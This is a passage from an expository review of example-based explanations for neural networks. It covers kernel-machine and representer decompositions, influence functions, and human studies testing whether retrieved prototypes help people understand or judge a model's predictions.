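where f₀ is the untrained network, N is the number of training examples, and ℓ′ₙ(t) is the derivative of the loss on example *n* with respect to the network's output at that time. For a squared loss it is proportional to the error, so here too the memory stores errors.

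Domingos wrote that the result "greatly enhances the interpretability" of network weights. In an interview in the University of Washington's *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"* (2020), he used an analogy to explain how a network can hold so many examples. Computing 3 × 21 is quicker than computing 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9, and the 5, the 7 and the 9 are "superposed" in the 21. The analogy is good, but it counts against the claim about interpretability, because somebody who computes 3 × 21 never multiplies 3 by 7, and the 21 could also have come from 10 and 11.

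Later work has corrected the theorem in two respects. To get one coefficient per training example, Domingos averages ℓ′ₙ over training, weighted by the similarity to the new input. The coefficients therefore change with every input, unlike a kernel machine's, which are fixed. Courtois, Morel and Arias call this dependence "difficult to interpret" in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), and *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) treats it as an open question whether the result is still a kernel machine.

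The other problem is that real training steps are not infinitely small. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that the resulting error is significant in practice. Their exact version is generally a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. For classifiers trained with the usual loss, they reduce it to a single kernel machine by counting the final log-softmax as part of the network. The derivative of the loss then depends only on the label and stays constant. The information about how wrong the network was on each example moves from the coefficients into the kernel, so the division between "how similar" and "how important" depends partly on how the formula is written.

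In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extended the formula to training with random batches and to common optimisers such as Adam. Their version holds for the expected output over training runs, up to a remainder proportional to the learning rate. They describe prediction as retrieval from a "feature-space memory". This is a fair summary of the mathematics, but a formula for the expected output explains a particular network's decision less directly than a formula for that network's own output would.

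### Representer points

A cleaner decomposition is available for the last layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, add a penalty λ‖W‖² on the last layer's weights to the training loss. If training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the penalty's pull on the weights exactly balances the pull of the *n* training examples. Solving for W gives

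score(x) = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · f), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × gradient of the loss on example *i*

Here *f* and fᵢ are the vectors that the last layer receives for the new input and for training example *i*, and the gradient is with respect to the scores. The sum has one term per training example and none for the starting weights, and it doesn't depend on the order of training. Positive terms raise a class's score and negative ones lower it.

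The negative terms can point to fixable faults in the training data. When a network mistook an antelope for a deer, the training images that most strongly lowered the score for "antelope" included many that showed antelopes beside other animals and carried the other animal's label. In another test, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images. Checking the examples with the largest αᵢ first uncovered about as many of the flipped labels as influence functions did. This is expected, because αᵢ is proportional to the error.

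Most networks were not trained this way, so an existing network needs a new last layer, trained with the penalty to imitate the old one. On CIFAR-10, this training took less than a minute, and the two networks' outputs had a correlation of almost 1. Oddly, the "error" on each example in the formula is now the difference between the original network's probabilities and the copy's, so the explanation of a decision consists of these small differences, each multiplied by 1/(2λn).

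The decomposition also uses only the last layer's input, while influence functions use the entire model (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). It is one of many possible decompositions. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, prove that any explanation by training examples that meets five mathematical conditions has the form αᵢ K(xᵢ, x), an importance times a similarity. The user chooses the similarity K, and even with K fixed, different sets of importances can produce exactly the same function.

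### What would change without an example

Influence functions instead describe how the network would behave if a certain example had not been in the training data. In the two-step example, the cat contributed 1.2 to the output of 1.0, so subtracting its entry leaves −0.2. But if we train again without the cat, the layer's output for the dog is already 0, so the dog's error signal is zero and the output for the new picture is 0.2. Leaving out the cat therefore lowers the output by 0.8, not 1.2, because the dog's entry depended on the earlier update from the cat. If the dog had come first, its entry would have been zero even with the cat in the training data.

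Retraining a large network once for every training example is out of the question, so researchers estimate the effect. Up to a constant factor, the estimate for a training example *z* and a test example *z*′ is

influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the two gradients say how the parameters affect the loss on each example, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how the rest of the data would hold the parameters in place. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) traces the idea to robust statistics.

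The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the estimates often match actual retraining poorly and come closer to a different quantity. According to *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), the estimates can in general predict only the effect of briefly continuing training on a slightly altered loss. The estimate for removing two examples is also just the sum of their separate estimates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that this additivity comes from the approximation and doesn't hold for real removal, where two examples can substitute for each other, as the two cat photographs did.

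Training is random, which would be a problem even for a perfect estimate. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how removing training examples changes the whole range of networks that training could produce. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another hardly changed the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

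Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested such estimates on small language models whose relevant training data they knew. They removed all sentences with a grammatical construction, or all sentences linking the two entities in a fact, and trained a second model without them to confirm that the first had learned the construction or fact from those sentences. The examples with high estimated influence were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact itself.

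None of this makes influence functions worse than retrieval weights. Influence functions describe how training examples shaped the network, while a retrieval weight describes how much it is reading from a stored memory now.

### Whether the form is too cheap

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, requires explanations of a network to be causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, among other things. The dual form is not falsifiable, because it follows from the way gradient descent updates weights, and no finding about a particular network could contradict it.

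Courtois and colleagues trained a large image network to fill in outlined shapes. It was almost 100% accurate on familiar kinds of shape but failed on an unusual one. They also trained a small network on a one-dimensional version of the task, and it learned the correct general rule, with an error of about one in ten million on inputs with twice as many edges as any in training. They trained both networks by gradient descent, so a formula that rewrites training as retrieval applies to both, even though only the small one learned the rule. Courtois and colleagues take the first network's failure as support for Domingos's view that networks merely interpolate between examples, but the second network's success suggests that the formula alone doesn't settle whether they do.

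So the claim that a decision comes from retrieval explains nothing unless it adds something to the algebraic rewriting. Designers of networks with a built-in memory can reply that it does for their networks, which make few reads, actually carry them out, and let a person edit or delete the stored patterns one at a time.

Of these, only the way the computation is carried out bears on faithfulness. A softmax memory computes a score for each stored pattern, and the readout depends on those scores. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by the finished weights and never compares the input with the cat from step 1. A computer could instead run the layer in its dual form and get the same output, and the list of entries would then be a faithful account of that program. Conversely, a memory that uses plain products without softmax can be collapsed into one matrix, as some fast versions of the transformer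 do, and its separate reads then disappear. A claim about retrieval is therefore about a particular program, not the function it computes. A memory that uses softmax can't be collapsed exactly into one matrix in this way, because it has to compare the query with each key before it can add anything up.

A read that takes place may still hardly matter, as with the Hopfield image classifier trained with strong augmentation.

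Having few reads mostly makes an explanation easier to understand. A sum of 384,000 terms describes a layer as accurately as a sum of three, but it is too long for anyone to follow. The number of terms affects faithfulness only when some are left out of the display. In that case, a nearly flat softmax over 2,500 slots has the same problem as the dual form, because the missing terms can make up much of the sum.

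Editing is also a convenience, though a valuable one, because it makes claims about the memory easy to test. Anyone who has recorded the training run can also delete an entry from an ordinary layer by subtracting eₜxₜᵀ from the weights. But the finished weights don't determine what the entries are, whereas a memory bank's slots exist regardless of their history.

The reply leaves out a difference in what the values mean, which matters at least as much to the person looking at the display. In a vote among stored labels, an exact copy of the new picture counts for its own label, whereas in the dual form it may contribute nothing. A built-in memory with freely learned values can lose this advantage, as ProtoAttend did when training penalised only the errors of its retrieved values.

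A network with a built-in memory also has an encoder, and the encoder's linear layers also have dual forms. If having the form of retrieval were enough to make something an explanation, the explanation would have to include the encoder's entire training history as well as the three ships on the display.

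## Whether retrieved examples help people understand a model

Only tests with people can show whether retrieved examples teach anyone about the network, even when the examples are as easy to take in as three ships beside a picture of a ship. Such tests are rare. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined 101 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging. Of these, 26 use image parts or past cases to explain predictions. Only four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful, and only two test them with people. One of those two had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert.

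Existing experiments give people different tasks. In some, people judge whether a prototype looks like the patch it matched, and in others they see a prediction with its explanation and judge whether the prediction is right. In a few, they predict what the network will output. This last task comes closest to measuring understanding of the network, because someone who knows birds can spot a wrong label without understanding the network.

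### Whether people see the same resemblance

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The studies tested two heatmap methods and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. For the prototype networks, participants rated how similar each prototype was to the patch of a bird photograph that the network had matched it to. With ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06).

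The result for ProtoPNet is less clear than the paper suggests. Its scores are not comparable between photographs, so the researchers correlated ranks instead. The correlations were −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, where negative numbers apparently mean agreement. Neither was significant, but the p-values are consistent with a sample of only about ten points. A correlation in a sample that small has to reach roughly 0.63 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement.

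Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argued that people use rating scales too differently for their ratings to be reliable. They instead showed people two matches at a time and asked which one paired the more similar regions. People could also answer "both" or "none". The study tested six prototype networks, and a method that only collects recurring patches, on images of birds, cars, and a set of dogs, cats and similar animals. People accepted 43% of the matches from the best network, TesNet, 40% of ProtoPNet's and 32% of ProtoPool's. These figures may be somewhat low, because people could pass over an acceptable match for a better one. But they must often have answered "none", because the average would have been at least 50% if they had always accepted at least one match.

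People rated the prototypes themselves higher, accepting 95% of TesNet's and 66% of ProtoPNet's as good reasons for calling the picture a bird, a car or a cat. So a network can store a clear picture of a head and then match it to something that looks quite different.

One version of TesNet, with only seven prototypes for seven classes of animal, reached about 88% accuracy, although its prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched. A classifier is correct whenever the right prototype is closer than the others, even if it is still far away. For example, if a fox is at distance 5 from the fox prototype and distance 6 from all the rest, the network correctly answers "fox" but displays a poor match.

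### Believing wrong predictions

In another HIVE task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the right predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so the explanations hardly helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Confusion about decision trees probably didn't cause this, since participants answered 86.5% of warm-up questions about a simple tree correctly.

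The researchers also showed participants explanations for four candidate species side by side and asked which species was correct. On photographs that the network had classified correctly, participants picked the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones, but their study can't quite establish this because no group judged predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to go on, since the researchers hid the species names. Participants may have just assumed that the computer was right. They did value the explanations, though. Before switching to a network without them, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

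### Visual matches and human-AI teams

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, asked 709 people whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Half the labels were wrong. One group saw only the label and a confidence score. Another also saw up to five of the training images that had voted for the label in a nearest-neighbour classifier.

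Two more groups worked with the classifiers EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Each classifier takes the 50 nearest training images, re-ranks them by how well five small patches match the new photograph, and chooses a label by a vote among the top 20. People saw up to five of the images with the winning label, with the matching patches outlined. The table gives the results for birds. Because half the labels were correct, two of the table's figures can be calculated from the others.

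| What people saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr matches | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr matches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

Seeing plain nearest neighbours made people trust the label more, whether it was right or wrong. The nearest pictures of a species look convincing even if the bird belongs to another species. The display also left out every neighbour labelled as a different species, and those might have been the most useful warning.

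The groups saw different photographs and labels, because the classifiers make different mistakes. Two further groups allow a cleaner comparison, because they saw the EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr images without the outlines. Their accuracy was 64.1% and 65.7%, no better than with no explanation. So the retrieved images alone didn't help, and the outlines added about four percentage points. Even with the outlines, people accepted almost half of the wrong labels.

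On photographs of everyday objects and animals, which most people already recognize, people without explanations were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% for people given explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues also formed teams in which the program accepted the classifier's most confident labels and people judged the rest. With CHM-Corr, this raised accuracy on everyday images from 85.4% to 87.9%, better than either the classifier or the people alone. But the team without explanations gained just as much, from 86.1% to 88.6%, so the improvement came from dividing the work. On birds, the CHM-Corr team gained 0.8 points and reached 86.3%, still below the 87.4% the ordinary network scored alone.

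### Clinicians reading ultrasound scans

Le and colleagues found only one study with practising clinicians, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, 65 in each of three stages. They first worked alone, then with a prototype network's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and its explanation, which compared parts of the scan with scans from the training data.

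The network's estimates reduced the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this change was not significant (p = 0.6). Confidence rose slightly with the explanations. Trust in the network did not change significantly and, if anything, fell.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians made larger errors than before. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would improve.

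Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, especially because the statistical tests treated each stage as if it had different participants. A lower error also wouldn't prove that the clinicians understood the network. The network's error was 9.4 days, so anyone who copied all its estimates would have easily beaten the group's average.

Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured appropriate reliance, which means following the network when its estimate is better than one's own and ignoring it when it is worse. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, but this change was again not significant.

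Research on other kinds of explanation in medicine has also had mixed results. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, found that written explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. When the AI was wrong, factually correct explanations made people more likely to agree with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do. In one of them, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

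### Predicting what the network will answer

People who understand a network should be able to predict its output. Davoodi and colleagues showed people a photograph with its ten strongest prototypes, each with a relative confidence and the number of its class, and asked which class the network had chosen. People were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 93% for TesNet, but only 49% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes.

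The high scores are weak evidence that the pictures helped people, who could have answered by counting which class number came up most often. The test also included only photographs for which the ten prototypes alone led the network to the same label. For ProtoPool, only 12% of bird photographs met that condition.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by hiding the explanations during the test. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images. Some saw a heatmap from one of six methods while they studied. Others saw no explanation, or saw a heatmap unrelated to the network, to control for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention. The experiments involved 1,150 people. The table shows how many outputs participants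 predicted correctly in the final session.

| What the network had to distinguish | No explanation | Unrelated heatmap | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% |

The heatmaps helped people discover that the husky network had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. They also helped with the leaves. On the foxes, no method was significantly better than giving people no explanation.

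A common faithfulness score, based on how much deleting the highlighted pixels lowers a prediction, didn't predict which heatmaps would be useful. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail when the highlighted regions look alike in both classes. Someone who learns that the network looks at a fox's ears still doesn't know what about the ears matters.

A retrieved example adds a second picture of the ears, but it may still not show which feature of them the model used. ProtoPNet's webbed-foot prototype turned out to match red feet, which nobody could have told from the pair of pictures. These studies don't show whether retrieved examples help people predict a model's outputs on new pictures, since Colin and colleagues tested only heatmaps, and in HIVE only heatmap users had to predict outputs. A simple experiment could test this by having people study predictions with their retrieved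 examples and then predict the model's outputs on new pictures without any examples.

### Scores that take the place of people

Experiments with people take time, so designers often compute scores instead. Schlinge and colleagues used 22 such measures to compare ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The table adds two measures from elsewhere, resemblance and coverage.

| Measure | What a program computes | What a good score leaves open |
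|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | How similar the input and the displayed image look | Whether the displayed image affected the prediction |
| Stability | How much scores and labels change after slight blur, noise or colour shifts | Whether the stable feature is the one a person sees |
| Consistency | How often a prototype lands on the same body part | Which property of that part matched |
| Coverage | How well the prototypes cover the labelled body parts | Whether those parts decided the label |
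| Diversity | How different the prototypes or their locations are | Whether the differences mean anything to a person |
| Compactness | How few prototypes respond to an image | Whether people understand those few |

Consistency was low for all three networks, since a typical prototype matched several different parts of the bird. Such a prototype can't simply stand for "wing", even if it matches a wing in the photograph shown. The networks differed in compactness. For an average bird photograph, about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes received at least a tenth of the top score, compared with 168 of ProtoPool's 205 and 68 for PIP-Net. ProtoPool's result fits the trouble that people had predicting its output.

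Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, define coverage and diversity exactly. A prototype counts as landing on a body part if its region covers more than a fifth of that part. Let precision be the share of prototypes that land on at least one part, and recall the share of parts on which at least one prototype lands. Then

coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance)/2

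Redundancy measures the overlap between the regions of prototypes on the same part, and imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts. ProtoPNet scores 0.443 for coverage and 0.152 for diversity. Lin and Wright's own network, which they trained to keep its prototypes apart and off the background, scores 0.596 for coverage and 0.427 for diversity. In their measurements, an older network, PixPNet, scores 0.450 for diversity but only 0.250 for coverage, so prototypes can be well spread without covering much of the bird.

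Neither formula uses the prediction. The bird photographs have 15 labelled parts. A program that drew one box around each of ten parts, without using any classifier, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/15. Its coverage would therefore be 0.80, higher than that of any network in the comparison.

A score can still track something that people find useful. In the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the displays that helped people reject wrong labels also contained more varied images than the plain neighbours did. But designers need to test such a link with people before relying on it. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well heatmaps located the object and how confident participants were in the predictions.

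### When help with the case is enough

A retrieved example can help a person judge a case without showing how the network reached its decision. Someone unsure about the label on a photo of a bird can compare the bird with five pictures of the species named, as they would with an illustrated field guide. The comparison can reveal a mistake even if the network chose the label for reasons unrelated to those pictures.

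Retrieved examples are worth showing if the person makes the final decision, knows what to compare, and decides better with the examples than with the prediction alone. A trial of the particular display has to establish this, and it should separately measure how people decide when the prediction is wrong. When people identified birds, their overall accuracy was almost the same with plain neighbours as with no explanation, but those shown neighbours accepted more of the network's wrong predictions. If the trial shows that the examples help, the designer can fairly describe them as similar cases for comparison, but not as the network's reasons.

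Examples that help people judge individual predictions are not enough for an auditor looking for a hidden shortcut. Suppose a network has learned that X-rays with a certain text marker usually come from a ward full of pneumonia patients. For a new patient from that ward, it retrieves other X-rays of pneumonia. A radiologist compares the lungs and correctly agrees with the diagnosis. The examples have helped with this patient, but they haven't shown the radiologist that the network relies on the marker and will fail at a hospital with different ones. Le and colleagues list text markers, image edges and coloured skin patches among the shortcuts that prototypes can pick up.

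Le and colleagues recommend separate tests for these purposes. To find out what the network uses, researchers can remove the highlighted region, remove single prototypes, or switch off all the prototypes if the network can reach a decision without them, and record what changes. Experts can then check whether the prototypes mean anything medically, and a trial with clinicians can show whether the explanations improve decisions. None of the studies Le and colleagues reviewed did all of this. To test for shortcuts, they suggest training a network on images with an artificial marker, counting how often its prototypes respond to the marker, and measuring accuracy once the marker is removed.

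Retrieved examples can still give an auditor the first hint that a network relies on an irrelevant feature. If every retrieved X-ray carries the same marker, the auditor may notice, and can then erase the marker from the new image to see whether the diagnosis changes. Finding nothing suspicious in the examples is much weaker evidence that the network is sound, because the networks that had learned traces of image compression also matched their bird photographs to plausible wings.
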